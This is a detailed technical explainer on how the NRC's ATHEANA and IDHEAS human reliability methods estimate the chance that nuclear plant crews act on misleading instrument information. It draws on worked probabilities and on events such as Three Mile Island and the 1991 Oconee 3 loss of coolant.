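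The team then considers whether other instruments would expose the fault, whether the crew could easily see them, how much work a check would involve, and whether operators have learned to trust their instruments too much. NRC cautions that these tables suggest possibilities and do not establish precise relationships. For example, an entry linking false readings with complacency gives the team a possibility to discuss, but it is not evidence that a particular fault will make a particular crew complacent.

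NRC also lists ways the information itself can go wrong. A sensor may be out of service for testing, or conditions may have gone beyond its range. Two apparently redundant readings may depend on the same source. A display may be on a back panel, or show a change so briefly or so slowly that nobody notices it. Some of these problems involve no broken equipment, so an analyst who considered only failure rates would miss them.

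A separate list covers instruments whose built-in assumptions can confuse operators, and one entry could make the steam-space leak more deceptive. Many level gauges compare the weight of water in a vessel with that of a reference leg, a separate column that is supposed to stay full. When pressure falls quickly, water in the reference leg can flash, or boil suddenly. Suppose half a metre of water with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre boils away, and the gauge assumes a density of 600 for the hot water in the vessel. If the weight of the steam is ignored, the displayed level rises by

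0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 600 = 0.83 metres

although the true level has not changed. An analyst could add this effect in Step 7. The crew would then see a level that was rising partly for a real reason and partly for a false one, and neither would mean that the primary circuit was filling. The relief valve's light might also show that it had closed. Each addition would make the crew's mistake more understandable, but the team would have to remember that it also made the scenario rarer, unless the leak itself had caused the extra problem.

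### Whether the crew would notice in time

In Step 8 the team works out what action would correct the mistake, how long the crew has to take it, and what new alarms or extra people might help. The team extends the scenario beyond the unsafe action and lists the cues in the order they would appear. The hardest part is judging how strong those cues would seem to a crew that already has an explanation.

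An event at Oconee 3 in March 1991 shows why counting cues is not enough. The reactor was shut down, and workers had fitted a blind flange, a plate that seals a pipe, to the wrong line. When a valve test opened the unsealed line, cooling water drained into the emergency sump. A sump alarm sounded, but that sump filled routinely and the operators took no action. When they saw the reactor vessel's level falling, they suspected the transmitter. They then attributed another sump alarm to washing in the building. They began to investigate only after an ultrasonic level alarm sounded, and a technician in the building confirmed that the level was falling.

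Even then, the operators opened valves from a storage tank to refill the vessel before they closed the leak. As a result, the plant lost another 4,300 gallons (16 cubic metres) of water, out of a total of about 14,000 gallons (53 cubic metres). It was without its normal cooling for about 18 minutes.

The alarms and level readings were correct, but the operators explained away three of them in a row, each time with a reason that could have been right in other circumstances. An analyst who treated those cues as independent chances to notice the leak would have greatly overestimated the chance of recovery.

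The same caution applies to the steam-space leak. Pressure in the tank that collects the valve's discharge, water in the containment sump and low pressure in the primary circuit could all reveal the leak. But a crew that believed the circuit was full might attribute the first two to a valve that had opened briefly and closed. The analyst has to judge whether later cues would correct that belief in time for the crew to close a second valve or restart injection.

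### Foresight and effort

The steam-space leak is a weak test of ATHEANA's predictive ability, because Three Mile Island was one of the events from which NRC developed the method. A better test is whether the search finds something that experienced plant staff had not foreseen. In an early trial at a pressurised-water reactor, training staff helped the analysts develop a deviation scenario and run it in the plant's simulator. NRC reports that the result was "even a little surprising" to everyone involved, including the trainers, who decided to add the scenario to the next year's training. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single plant and from the method's developers.

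The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards liked ATHEANA's qualitative analysis and its attention to context. But it found the search complex and feared that the cost would discourage people from trying it. The committee also noted that the industry had already considered many deviations when it wrote its symptom-based procedures, and wanted ATHEANA's analysts to use that work. After seeing an example involving a fire, the committee was not convinced that the results improved on those of simpler methods enough to justify the effort. The example had not explicitly identified its error-forcing contexts.

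The committee mainly asked for a screening process, so that analysts could reserve the full search for the actions that merited it. In 2000, NRC acknowledged that it still needed better ways to screen scenarios and make results repeatable. NRC's 2007 user's guide advises analysts on when to use ATHEANA and includes a task for discarding deviations that do not deserve further analysis.

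## How does ATHEANA put a probability on acting on wrong information?

Once analysts have found a scenario that could mislead a crew, they estimate how often it would end in failure. In its 2000 guidelines, NRC divided that estimate into three probabilities: that the misleading context arises during the accident, that the crew then takes the unsafe action, and that nobody corrects the mistake before serious damage follows. A crew might take the same action in several different contexts, so the analysts add the contributions together:

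P(failure | S) = Σ P(context | S) × P(unsafe action | context, S) × P(no recovery | unsafe action, context, S)

Here S is the accident sequence from the PRA, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ is a sum over all the contexts, including the expected course of the accident. The contexts must not overlap, and together they should cover every way the sequence could run. Otherwise the sum will count some cases twice or leave some out.

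NRC's 2007 user's guide gives a shorter version without the recovery term, because the experts who estimate the chance of the unsafe action also allow for the crew's chance of correcting it. The guide's example concerns feed and bleed, an emergency cooling method in which the crew pumps water into the reactor's primary circuit and releases hot water through a relief valve. In 90 per cent of cases the accident runs as expected, and in the other 10 per cent it is much harder to handle. The crew might never start the cooling, or might stop it too early.

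| Unsafe action | Probability in the expected case | Probability in the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts the cooling | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Stops it too early | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The probability of failure is

0.9 × (0.01 + 0.0001) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.00909 + 0.011 = 0.02009

so the harder tenth of cases contributes more than half of the total.

Analysts do not always need a numerical probability. If the question is only whether something could mislead operators into stopping safety injection too soon, the NRC accepts a description of the conditions. A rating of high, medium or low may be enough to choose between two designs.

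### How often the context arises

NRC ranks the sources of data for the plant conditions in a context. Statistics from operating experience come first, ideally from the plant itself and otherwise from the industry. If the condition is too rare or nobody has recorded it, the team turns to engineering calculations, then to experts who can give a number, and finally to experts who can only say something like "rarely", which the team must convert to a number.

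For wrong displays, useful records include instrument failures, failures of several instruments together, time out of service for repair or testing, and calibration mistakes. Analysts still have to adjust a gauge's overall failure rate, because it includes obvious failures that wouldn't mislead anyone. Suppose a gauge fails once in 50 years, and one failure in ten leaves it stuck at a believable value. Believable failures then occur 0.002 times a year. If technicians find each one after a week, the chance that the gauge is stuck when an accident begins is 0.002 × 7/365, or about 1 in 26,000. But a gauge stuck at its normal reading seems to work as long as the plant runs normally. If nobody notices the fault until a yearly test, it lasts six months on average, and the chance rises to 0.002 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000.

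Some human factors follow from the scenario. If no procedure covers the deviation, every crew that meets it will lack one, so that factor has a probability of 1. Others, such as the early hours of the morning or an unusual mix of people on shift, occur independently of the scenario, and analysts can estimate how often from plant records. Since adding one of these independent factors also makes the context rarer, NRC advises analysts to concentrate on those that raise the product of the context's probability and the probability of the error in that context.

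That advice needs care, because crews that are both tired and misled are only some of the misled crews, so the narrower context can never contribute more than the wider one. If adding fatigue raises the product, the earlier estimate must have assumed an alert crew. The analyst should then include both the tired and alert cases in the sum.

### How likely the crew is to act

The 2000 guidelines treat an unsafe action differently depending on how likely the context makes it. If the action is virtually certain, NRC recommends a probability of 0.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 1.0. In their example, an instrument has failed or is misleading, its reading meets the conditions in the procedure, the crew has little or nothing to check it against, and the action is normal for what the crew believes is happening.

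A probability of 0.5 is an odd choice for an action described as virtually certain, especially as it is the lowest value in its own range. NRC offered it as an initial value for analysts who did not need much precision, and did not derive it from measurements. The choice has a limited effect on the final figure, since the true value can be at most twice as high. The decision to call a context compelling matters more, because another analyst might judge the same context merely difficult, assign 0.05 and cut the estimated risk tenfold.

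If the context is too weak to raise the usual chance of error, analysts take the probability from a conventional HRA method. For the many contexts in between, NRC prefers to rely on the plant's operator trainers, who have watched many crews in the simulator and know how to build scenarios that crews fail. If a consistent fraction of crews takes the unsafe action in similar conditions, that fraction becomes the estimate.

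Trainers' experience is a better guide to common errors than to rare ones. Even if the true probability of failure were 14 per cent, trainers who watched 20 crews would have about one chance in 20 of seeing no failures.

### Two borrowed methods

When trainers have no relevant experience, NRC suggests two existing methods. One is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams published in 1988. The analyst picks the generic task that best matches the action and multiplies its failure probability by factors for bad conditions. For example, a routine, highly practised task starts with a failure probability of 0.02, and a complex task that needs a high level of understanding starts at 0.16. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply this probability by up to 17, a shortage of time by up to 11, and poor or ambiguous feedback by up to 4. The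 analyst decides how much of each maximum applies.

HEART is poorly suited to wrong displays because none of the factors that NRC lists describes a reading that is clear, plausible and false. The nearest ones, such as poor feedback or a low signal-to-noise ratio, concern information that is hard to interpret. In the only generic task that includes an automated supervisory system, the system interprets the plant accurately. An analyst therefore has to represent a false display indirectly, usually as an unfamiliar situation. NRC also warns against counting the same difficulty twice, limits the analyst to the two or three most important factors, and calls for a review of any estimate of 0.1 or more in case it is too pessimistic.

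The alternative is SLIM, the success likelihood index method. Experts rate each relevant condition, for instance from 0 for the worst case to 1 for the best, and weight the ratings by importance. The weighted sum is an index, which the analyst converts into a probability P with

log P = a × index + b

The analyst finds a and b from two anchor points, which are index values whose probabilities are already known or assumed. If the experts' index is 0.32 and the anchor probabilities are 1.0 for the worst conditions and 0.001 for the best, the estimate is 0.11. If the analyst sets the worst case at 0.1 instead, the estimate falls by a factor of nearly five, to 0.023, even though the experts' ratings haven't changed.

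NRC proposed using SLIM to judge how likely an error mechanism is to occur, and then how likely it is to produce the unsafe action. To help with the second judgment, NRC rated several mechanisms as very likely to lead to an unsafe action, including tunnel vision, confirmation bias, garden-path events, masking and misleading information. It gave a low rating to several others, including an impasse and a late change of plan.

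The ranking reflects how many past events involved each mechanism and how severe those events were, so, like the event reports, it leaves out the crews who coped.

### The steam-space break in figures

NRC did put numbers on the leak from the pressuriser's steam space. The team considered three ways in which it could occur without the relief valve's light revealing it:

- The relief valve's disk could separate from its stem and lodge where it did not block the flow, so that the light showed "closed". NRC considered this far rarer than an ordinary stuck-open valve.
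- A safety valve could stick open. Safety or relief valves open in 0.005 events a year, and the chance of sticking is 0.005, which gives about 0.00003 a year.
- The pressuriser or the pipe that joins it to the main circuit could break. NRC took the rate for the whole primary circuit, 0.005 a year, and assumed that a tenth of it applied here, which gives 0.0005 a year.

The total is 0.00053 a year, or one such leak in about 1,900 years of operation. Breaks account for roughly 94 per cent, a share that depends on the assumed tenth. The relief valve with the false light is too rare to change the total. So in the scenario most like Three Mile Island, almost all of the estimated risk comes from the pressuriser level, which can mislead without any instrument fault, rather than from a faulty indicator.

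The analysts judged that one crew in ten would interrupt injection. Of the crews that kept it running, they expected one in 100 to later fail to switch the pumps to water collected in the containment sump before the storage tank runs dry. Together these errors lead to core damage about 0.00005 times a year, nearly all of it from crews that stop injection.

NRC then allowed for the technical support centre, where engineers outside the control room review the event. The team estimated a roughly 1 in 100 chance that these engineers would fail to recognise steam forming in the primary circuit. This lowered the estimated frequency to about 0.0000005 a year, or once in two million years.

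That last factor reduces the estimated risk a hundredfold, but it is a judgement with little support. The same analysis describes few other cues and little time to act once the procedures finally require a different response. Outsiders did help at Three Mile Island, but only after core damage had begun. If the engineers missed the problem one time in ten, the estimated risk would be ten times higher.

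The analysts used HEART to check their figures. They treated stopping the pumps as a routine task with a base error probability of 0.02 and multiplied by 11 for unfamiliarity, which gave 0.22, with a range of 0.08 to 0.5. They considered this reasonably consistent with their own 0.10. But an analyst could argue that deciding whether the reactor has enough water is a complex task, and the same multiplier would then give 0.16 × 11 = 1.76, which is too high to be a probability. For the switch to sump water, HEART gave 0.16, sixteen times the analysts' 0.01. They noted the difference and kept their own figure.

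A faulty instrument matters more in another of NRC's scenarios, which involves a somewhat larger leak. One pressure channel is out of service and the other sticks at about 600 pounds per square inch (4.1 megapascals), so the crew sees signs that it may soon be able to stop injection. NRC did not fully quantify this case, but in an earlier trial of a very similar scenario, analysts put the probability of the crew's error at 0.8 and of failure to recover from it at 0.1. Crews that faced this fault would therefore fail to prevent damage 8 per cent of the time. Yet the instrument failure was so improbable at that plant that the scenario added very little to the risk.

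NRC did not regard low frequency as a sufficient reason to ignore a dangerous scenario. It made this argument about a leak that starts small and grows after the crew has shut down pumps it will need again. The estimated core-damage frequency was 0.0000035 a year, seven times the final figure for the steam-space break. The team compared its approach to a physician investigating an unlikely but serious disease, and added that the frequency might be wrong for a particular plant. The example also shows how loosely analysts can translate judgement into numbers. They gave a probability of 0.30 that crews would fail to restart the pumps and explained that crews were "only slightly more likely" to restart them than not, but 0.30 means that seven crews in ten would restart them.

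### Five cues that were not independent

After listing the cues that could expose the mistake, analysts judge the chance that the crew would miss all of them. The NRC gives no formula for this, but it uses the 1991 loss of cooling water at Oconee 3 to show how a simple calculation can go wrong.

Imagine an analyst who knows which cues the Oconee crew received but not how the crew responded. The analyst might give a 0.1 chance of missing the first sump alarm and a 0.003 chance of failing to act on the falling water level in the reactor vessel. Allowing 0.1 for each of the next three cues gives

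0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000003

or 3 in 10 million. The example stops at five cues because it assumes that damage would have occurred by the sixth. In the real event the fuel stayed under water. But the crew did pass all five cues without closing the leak, although it began to investigate after the fourth. About 23 minutes went by before the operators decided to check the line they had opened.

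If the calculation were right, only about one such leak in three million would go this far, and the industry has had far too few leaks for an event that rare to be likely. The Oconee event is therefore very hard to reconcile with the calculated figure of 3 in 10 million. It cannot show how often crews miss five cues, though, because NRC chose it knowing that the response had gone badly.

The 0.003 is a poor fit for the Oconee event even by itself. It comes from a handbook's figures for leaving out a step in a written procedure, but the Oconee operators saw the level falling and suspected that the transmitter was faulty.

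The larger error is to multiply the chances as if each cue found a fresh crew with an open mind. Suppose that one crew in 20 starts with a firm but mistaken explanation and misses each cue with a probability of 0.8, while the other 19 miss each cue with a probability of 0.1. The average chance of missing a cue is 0.135. If the cues were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.135⁵, or about 0.00004. The correct figure is

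0.05 × 0.8⁵ + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ = 0.016

which is more than 350 times higher. A crew that has missed four cues is almost certainly one that holds the mistaken explanation, so it will probably miss the fifth as well. Adding more cues of the same kind therefore helps much less than the simple multiplication suggests. Something that challenges the explanation itself, such as a newcomer with a different idea, may help more.

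This is a problem for the 2007 procedure, which lets analysts drop a deviation scenario before calculating anything if they judge recovery very likely. Someone reading the list of Oconee's cues in advance could easily have made that judgement. NRC warns analysts against optimism, because early beliefs are hard to break and distractions can hide new cues. But it provides no detailed model of dependence and leaves the experts to decide how much an earlier mistake should affect a later action.

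### Criticism from reviewers

In June 1998, four outside specialists spent two days in Seattle reviewing a draft of ATHEANA. *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review* presents their comments with replies from Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, who developed the method. The reviewers praised the search for error-forcing contexts, but one comment was that the quantification was "weak", the numbers from the first demonstration were "unsubstantiated", and such heavy dependence on expert judgement might make the results unreliable. Another suggestion was that ATHEANA's real value lay in exploring how failures occur, and that it might be better to separate this from producing numbers.

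The developers accepted that analysts needed more guidance to reach consistent results. In the full exchange, which NRC reprinted in 2000, they also argued that the lack of data on crews in real accidents limits the precision of any HRA method. This is true, but the lack of data justifies wider uncertainty ranges more than it justifies the particular numbers in the demonstration.

Several reviewers wanted other ways to estimate the probability of the unsafe action. The developers agreed that a method like SLIM could work, but said that choosing anchor points would be difficult. They rejected one reviewer's proposal for tables showing the effect of each separate factor, arguing that operators are misled by a combination of conditions and not by each condition alone. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to HEART, which multiplies separate factors and which the developers had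 used in the demonstration. The developers conceded that their treatment of recovery was a problem and that they had no explicit way to model dependence between actions.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also considered the quantification immature when it reviewed the revised draft in 1999. The NRC later developed a different procedure, which relies on expert judgement even more openly and uses neither HEART nor SLIM.

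### Asking experts for evidence

In the 2007 procedure, a facilitator brings together about three to six people who know the plant, including operators if possible and preferably trainers. The NRC wants them in one room so that the facilitator can notice when someone is holding back a doubt. The facilitator's wording also matters, because an operator who is asked about the chance of failing to start a needed pump will explain why that could never happen. The same operator may answer quite differently when given a set of readings and asked what to do next. The second question is better for a misleading display because it does not reveal that the pump is needed.

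The group first shares its evidence, such as simulator experience, the timing of the cues and weaknesses in the procedures. Each expert then explains how hard the correct action would be in that context. The facilitator asks for probabilities only after this, and provides calibration points to help people who are not used to giving them.

| Chance that the crew fails | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
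| Certain | 1.0 | All crews fail |
| Likely | 0.5 | 5 in 10 fail |
| Infrequent | 0.1 | 1 in 10 fails |
| Unlikely | 0.01 | 1 in 100 fails |
| Extremely unlikely | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 fails |

Experts may choose values between these points. A value of 0.5, which meant a virtually certain error in 2000, now means a likely one. If the group believes that a false display would mislead every crew, it can now assign 1.0.

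The facilitator asks each expert for the highest believable probability, then the lowest, and only then the most likely value, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts explain their figures, revise them if they wish, and agree on a single distribution.

NRC acknowledges that no method of combining the experts' estimates is provably correct. If three experts choose 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.20, but the geometric average (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together) is 0.037. They differ because the ordinary average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the lowest estimate pulls the geometric average down. NRC therefore advises the group to draw a rough distribution that covers the extremes and reflects where the estimates cluster, which at least shows how widely the experts disagree.

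The experts' ranges may be too narrow. NRC treats each expert's lowest and highest values as the 1st and 99th percentiles, so the true value should fall between them 98 per cent of the time. Yet the guide cites research in which people's 98 per cent ranges missed the true value in half the cases. NRC's remedy is a facilitator who understands the common biases and challenges the experts' reasoning. NRC also notes that experienced weather forecasters estimate probabilities very well, but forecasters soon learn whether it rained. Trainers get similar feedback on scenarios they run often, but nobody gets much on a rare leak combined with a rare instrument fault.

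Finally, the group compares all its estimates to check that the harder actions have the higher probabilities. This can catch an estimate that is out of order, but not a whole set that is too low. The estimates can still affect regulation. The NRC used a shortened form of ATHEANA to study pressurised thermal shock, in which sudden cooling threatens a reactor vessel that is still under pressure. That work contributed to the NRC's finding that it could relax the relevant rule without adding significant risk.

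## How does IDHEAS treat misleading or incorrect information?

IDHEAS analysts use a table to find much of what an ATHEANA team would ask experts to estimate. They judge how complete and reliable the crew's information is, look up the matching error probability, and adjust it for other conditions. In the version for plant events and inspection findings, the table assigns misleading key information an error probability of 0.3, regardless of the instrument or accident. Using the table is quicker and should make results more consistent between analysts. But the results depend heavily on where the 0.3 came from and whether the analyst chose the right row.

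### The IDHEAS family

The general method, IDHEAS-G, describes mental failures at three levels of detail and offers several ways to estimate a probability. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that using all of its detail can take a lot of time. The two working methods are simpler. The at-power version covers only control-room crews following emergency procedures, while IDHEAS-ECA also covers work outside the control room.

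The numbers in IDHEAS-ECA come mostly from its companion data collection, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra. It sorts error rates from plants, simulators, other industries, laboratories and expert panels into 27 tables.

In IDHEAS-ECA, a task can fail in five ways. Four correspond closely to ATHEANA's steps (detection, understanding, decision-making and execution), and the fifth is poor coordination between teams. The method assumes that the stages before a failure succeeded, so a crew that fails at understanding has detected its cues correctly, and a crew that fails at decision-making understands the plant's condition correctly but chooses a wrong response.

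### The information factor

One of the 20 performance-influencing factors in IDHEAS, "information availability and reliability", covers whether the crew can perceive the information a task needs and whether that information is reliable and arrives in time. It is one of three base factors, along with scenario familiarity and task complexity. A base factor can raise the chance of error from very low to very high on its own. The other 17 factors only multiply the error probability that the base factors give.

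Xing and colleagues list these states of the information, with a base probability of error for each:

| State of the information | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information is reliable and complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporarily incomplete or not readily available | Not applicable | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Moderately incomplete: a small portion of key information is missing | Not applicable | 0.05 | 0.05 |
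| Largely incomplete: key information is masked or a key indication is missing | Not applicable | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly unreliable: the crew knows the source could be temporarily unreliable, or readings go out of date | Not applicable | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moderately unreliable: the crew probably recognises that the source could be unreliable, or key information conflicts | Not applicable | 0.05 | 0.05 |
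| Highly unreliable: key information is highly uncertain | Not applicable | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extremely unreliable: key information is misleading or inaccurate | Not applicable | 0.3 | 0.3 |

IDHEAS gives no error probabilities for misleading information under detection, because accurately reading a false display counts as successful detection. The Crystal River crew, for example, correctly read the spray valve's misleading lights. If a display is hard to see or buried among others, the analyst accounts for that under task complexity or the human-system interface.

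The last row covers correct readings that mislead as well as false ones, so the pressuriser level in a steam-space leak qualifies.

The rows for unreliable information depend partly on what the crew knows, which is hard to judge. An analyst who took the Crystal River crew's briefing about the indicator at face value could choose the row for a crew that knows its source may be unreliable, at 0.01, while one who noticed that the crew made no use of the warning would choose 0.3. The choice changes the estimate thirtyfold, and the lower figure would be applied to a crew that the lights did mislead. The choice should depend on whether the crew is likely to doubt this reading at the moment it matters.

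### Where the 0.3 came from

The evidence in IDHEAS-DATA for the information factor includes a simulator test in which ten crews faced a loss of feedwater. A condensate pump was running, so the crews lowered the pressure in the steam generators to let it supply water. But the pump was degraded, and the steam generators would run dry before their pressure was low enough. The crews were supposed to start feed and bleed when the levels in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. Two of the three level gauges had stuck, one at 16 per cent and the other at 14, so the display could never show that this condition was met. Seven of the ten crews failed to start feed and bleed when the true levels met the condition.

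The draft classifies this result as masked or missing information, although its entry describes gauges that indicated the levels incorrectly. IDHEAS-ECA gives masked or missing information a base probability of 0.2 and incorrect information 0.3, both well below the observed failure rate of 0.7. If the true failure rate were 0.3, seven or more of ten crews would fail only about 1 per cent of the time.

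The base probability of 0.3 could still be right, because it is supposed to exclude extra burdens, and the crews were also busy with the depressurisation. A workload multiplier of about 2.3 is plausible and would raise 0.3 to 0.7. But a single test with ten crews cannot show how many failures came from the gauges and how many from the workload.

The draft also uses evidence from aviation. Sarter and colleagues had pilots fly a simulator in icing conditions, under time pressure, and recorded how often the aircraft reached early buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall. This happened in 7.9 per cent of cases when a status display gave accurate and timely information, and in 20.6 per cent when pilots had no display and information came late. When the display was inaccurate 30 per cent of the time, it happened in 73.6 per cent of cases, far more often than with no display. (The draft's text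 lists the three conditions in a different order from its table, but only the table's order makes sense, since late information is unlikely to have produced the best flying.)

Laboratory work points the other way. Albantakis and Deco had college students choose between two or four alternatives while the proportion of consistent information fell from 100 to 10 per cent. The error rate rose from almost zero to about 0.4 with two choices and 0.6 with four. Random guessing would give error rates of 0.5 and 0.75, so inconsistent information moved the students towards chance but not past it. This limits the experiment's use, because a believable false reading can raise errors above chance by giving everyone the same reason to choose the same wrong answer.

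The closest match to 0.3 is a figure of 0.32 from an expert panel, described below. NRC staff ranked their evidence by how directly it applied to plant operation, with nuclear operating and simulator data first, then operational data from other industries, then experiments, then expert judgement on nuclear tasks. By that ranking, the evidence from the ten crews should have counted for more than the panel's estimate. But the staff also had to separate the effect of each factor from the others, and in 2019 they did this by hand because there was too little data for a stable statistical fit. The 0.3 is therefore best read as an informed judgement that happens to agree with the panel's, not as an observed error rate.

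### Misleading and discounted data in the at-power version

The at-power version divides a crew's possible failures more finely, into 14 crew failure modes. Each has a decision tree, in which the analyst answers questions about the situation and follows the branches to a probability. Six specialists from the NRC and the nuclear industry estimated the probabilities through a formal process. They assumed that crews are licensed, use emergency procedures and check each other's work.

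In one failure mode, the crew's primary source of information is wrong and the crew fails to use an alternative. Xing and colleagues record two of the panel's estimates for it. About one crew in 80 fails (0.012) if the primary source is obviously incorrect, and nearly a third do (0.32) if it is not. Here too the draft's text and table match the values to the conditions differently, and the table's version is the plausible one. The 27-fold difference suggests that the panel thought the main danger lay in how believable the fault was, since a gauge that reads slightly high may be no more broken than one that reads zero.

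In another failure mode, the crew dismisses or discounts critical data, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the hot discharge pipe. The panel estimated a 0.25 probability of this failure when the crew has already formed an inappropriate bias about the situation.

IDHEAS-ECA handles this second problem under scenario familiarity, where "mismatched mental models" and a bias towards wrong strategies have a base probability of 0.026, about a tenth of the panel's estimate. Other data may have lowered the IDHEAS-ECA value, and the two descriptions are not identical, but the gap is large for a problem that has contributed so much to real accidents. If an analyst treated trusting the false light and dismissing the true warnings as separate chances to fail, the combined probability of failure would be 0.49 with the panel's estimates and 0.32 with the IDHEAS-ECA values.

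### The calculation

IDHEAS-ECA divides the human error probability into two parts. Pc is the chance that the crew makes a mistake even though it has enough time. Pt is the chance that the crew runs out of time even though it works at a normal pace and without complications. Xing and colleagues combine them as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

The crew succeeds only if it avoids both kinds of failure, so the formula multiplies the two chances of success and subtracts the result from 1.

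For the time part, the analyst estimates a range for the time the crew needs and another for the time it has, and fits a probability distribution to each. Then

Pt = P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] × f(t) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. F(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time available. NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for the time required, because it has a long tail and a few crews usually take much longer than the rest.

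The cognitive part begins with the base factors. For each way the task could fail, the analyst calculates

base = 1 − (1 − P_information) × (1 − P_familiarity) × (1 − P_complexity)

If all three terms are zero, the analyst uses a minimum instead: 0.0001 for detection or execution, and 0.001 for understanding, decision-making or coordination between teams. The other 17 factors then enter as weights:

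P_failure = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ Re

Each weight w is the error rate with a bad condition present divided by the error rate without it. The increases add up and do not multiply, so conditions with weights of 2 and 3 raise the base fourfold, not sixfold. Re is a recovery factor. It equals 1 if the analyst gives no credit for correcting the mistake, and grows as correction becomes more likely. Finally,

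Pc = 1 − (1 − P_detection) × (1 − P_understanding) × (1 − P_decision) × …

with one term for each kind of failure that applies. If an action contains several critical tasks, the analyst combines their probabilities in the same way.

### The same diagnosis with good and bad information

Xing and colleagues work through a case in which a plant has lost all feedwater and the crew must start feed and bleed. The cue is a low level in three steam generators or high pressure in the pressuriser. They treat the information as reliable because it comes from control-room indications. This assumption is generous, because the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was also a control-room indication.

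In the analysis, detection has a failure probability of 0.003 because the crew has several readings to follow. Understanding has the minimum probability, 0.001. Decision-making has a probability of 0.0012, which is the minimum multiplied by 1.2 for emotional stress. Execution starts at 0.001 for a straightforward procedure with many steps, and a sense of urgency triples it to 0.003.

Now suppose that the steam generator gauges have stuck at believable levels, so that the key information is misleading. If the analyst changes only the value for understanding, the figures become:

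| Part of the estimate | Sound information | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Understanding | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Decision-making | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Execution | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Pc | 0.0082 | 0.305 |
| Pt | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Human error probability | 0.0082 | 0.305 |

The diagnosis is 300 times more likely to fail than with sound information. The whole action is only 37 times more likely to fail, because the other steps contributed most of the risk when the information was sound. The action's estimated failure probability with sound information is similar to other estimates. SPAR-H, an older NRC method, gives 0.02, and the geometric mean of ten industry PRAs is 0.013.

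The figure of 37 depends on several choices. The table also gives 0.3 for decision-making, and an analyst who applied it there too would get 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 for that step and 0.55 for the whole action. But a decision failure presupposes that the crew has understood the situation correctly. A crew that has recognized that the gauges are false should not receive the full penalty again, so 0.305 seems the better interpretation of the rules. An exception would be a case where the choice of response depends on another false reading.

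Conflicting readings create a similar problem. If one gauge is right and another wrong, the information table gives 0.05 for a conflict in key information, and the task complexity table gives 0.1 for conflicting information, cues or symptoms. Entering both produces a base of 0.145 for what may be a single disagreement between two gauges. Xing and colleagues warn against such double counting and advise analysts to settle the base factors first, but that doesn't resolve the problem here because both entries belong to base factors. A visible conflict also gives the crew a chance to discover the fault. The information table partly reflects this, since 0.05 is much lower than 0.3.

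#### Credit for recovery

A recovery factor of 10 for understanding would cut the result for misleading information from 0.305 to 0.037. IDHEAS-ECA gives no reference values for this factor. Analysts may apply a recovery factor only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, has cues that reveal the failure, has someone watching for those cues, and would see them in time. The at-power panel's recovery factors range from 2 to 20, which would put the feed-and-bleed result between 0.16 and 0.02.

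Simulator evidence suggests that a misled crew should get little credit for correcting its errors. Massaiu and Holmgren observed five American crews in three demanding emergencies, and IDHEAS-DATA includes their counts by type of error. The crews corrected two of five detection errors and five of 18 execution errors, but only one of 17 errors of understanding. If the proportion for errors of understanding held generally, Re would be about 1.06, which is almost no credit. Five crews are too few to be conclusive, and the scenarios were unusually hard, but the pattern agrees with what happened at Oconee, where the operators explained away each new alarm. Xing and colleagues also say that no two opportunities to correct an error are truly independent, and that the base probabilities already reflect crew members checking each other's work.

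#### A late cue

A false reading can also affect the time part, which the table above leaves unchanged. In the original example, the crew has between 18 and 22 minutes after the cue and needs between 8 and 11. If the gauges lag and the crew sees the cue 8 minutes late, the time available shrinks to between 10 and 14 minutes. If we fit the distributions as Xing and colleagues do, Pt rises from about 0.00005 to about 0.2, even if the crew then diagnoses the problem perfectly. An analyst who accounts for a slow or frozen display only through the information factor could miss most of its effect.

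#### When automation fails

Faults in automation are harder to place in the tables. IDHEAS-DATA cites an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing two other tasks. Those with an automated aid that was 91 per cent reliable missed 41 per cent of targets, apparently counting only those on which the aid failed, while those without the aid missed 3 per cent. The draft lists this result under the transparency of systems and controls, but notes that it also fits misleading information.

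In IDHEAS-ECA, if a system's failure modes are not transparent to the crew, the weight for understanding is 2, which raises the minimum error probability from 0.001 to 0.002. If the information is misleading, the probability is 0.3. An analyst who recorded a failing aid only as a lack of transparency, rather than as misleading information, would get a result 150 times lower for the same step.

### Where the chance of the fault belongs

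The 0.3 applies once the information is already misleading and doesn't measure how often that happens. ATHEANA's formula has a term for the probability of the misleading context, but the IDHEAS-ECA formulas don't, so analysts have to include that probability elsewhere in the PRA.

Xing and colleagues do provide a place for it. They tell analysts to look for deviations from the PRA's standard scenario that would change how people perform, and to define new human failure events where needed, with matching changes to the event trees or fault trees. The stuck gauges would then become an event in the PRA with their own probability. One branch would carry the crew's error probability with sound gauges and the other the probability with stuck ones. If the gauges were stuck in one of every 1,000 such accidents, the overall probability of failure would be

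0.999 × 0.0082 + 0.001 × 0.305 = 0.0085

compared with 0.0082 if they never stuck. The fault would have to be present in about one accident in 38 before it accounted for half of all failures. Rarity limits the risk here, as it did for the faulty pressure channel in the ATHEANA trial.

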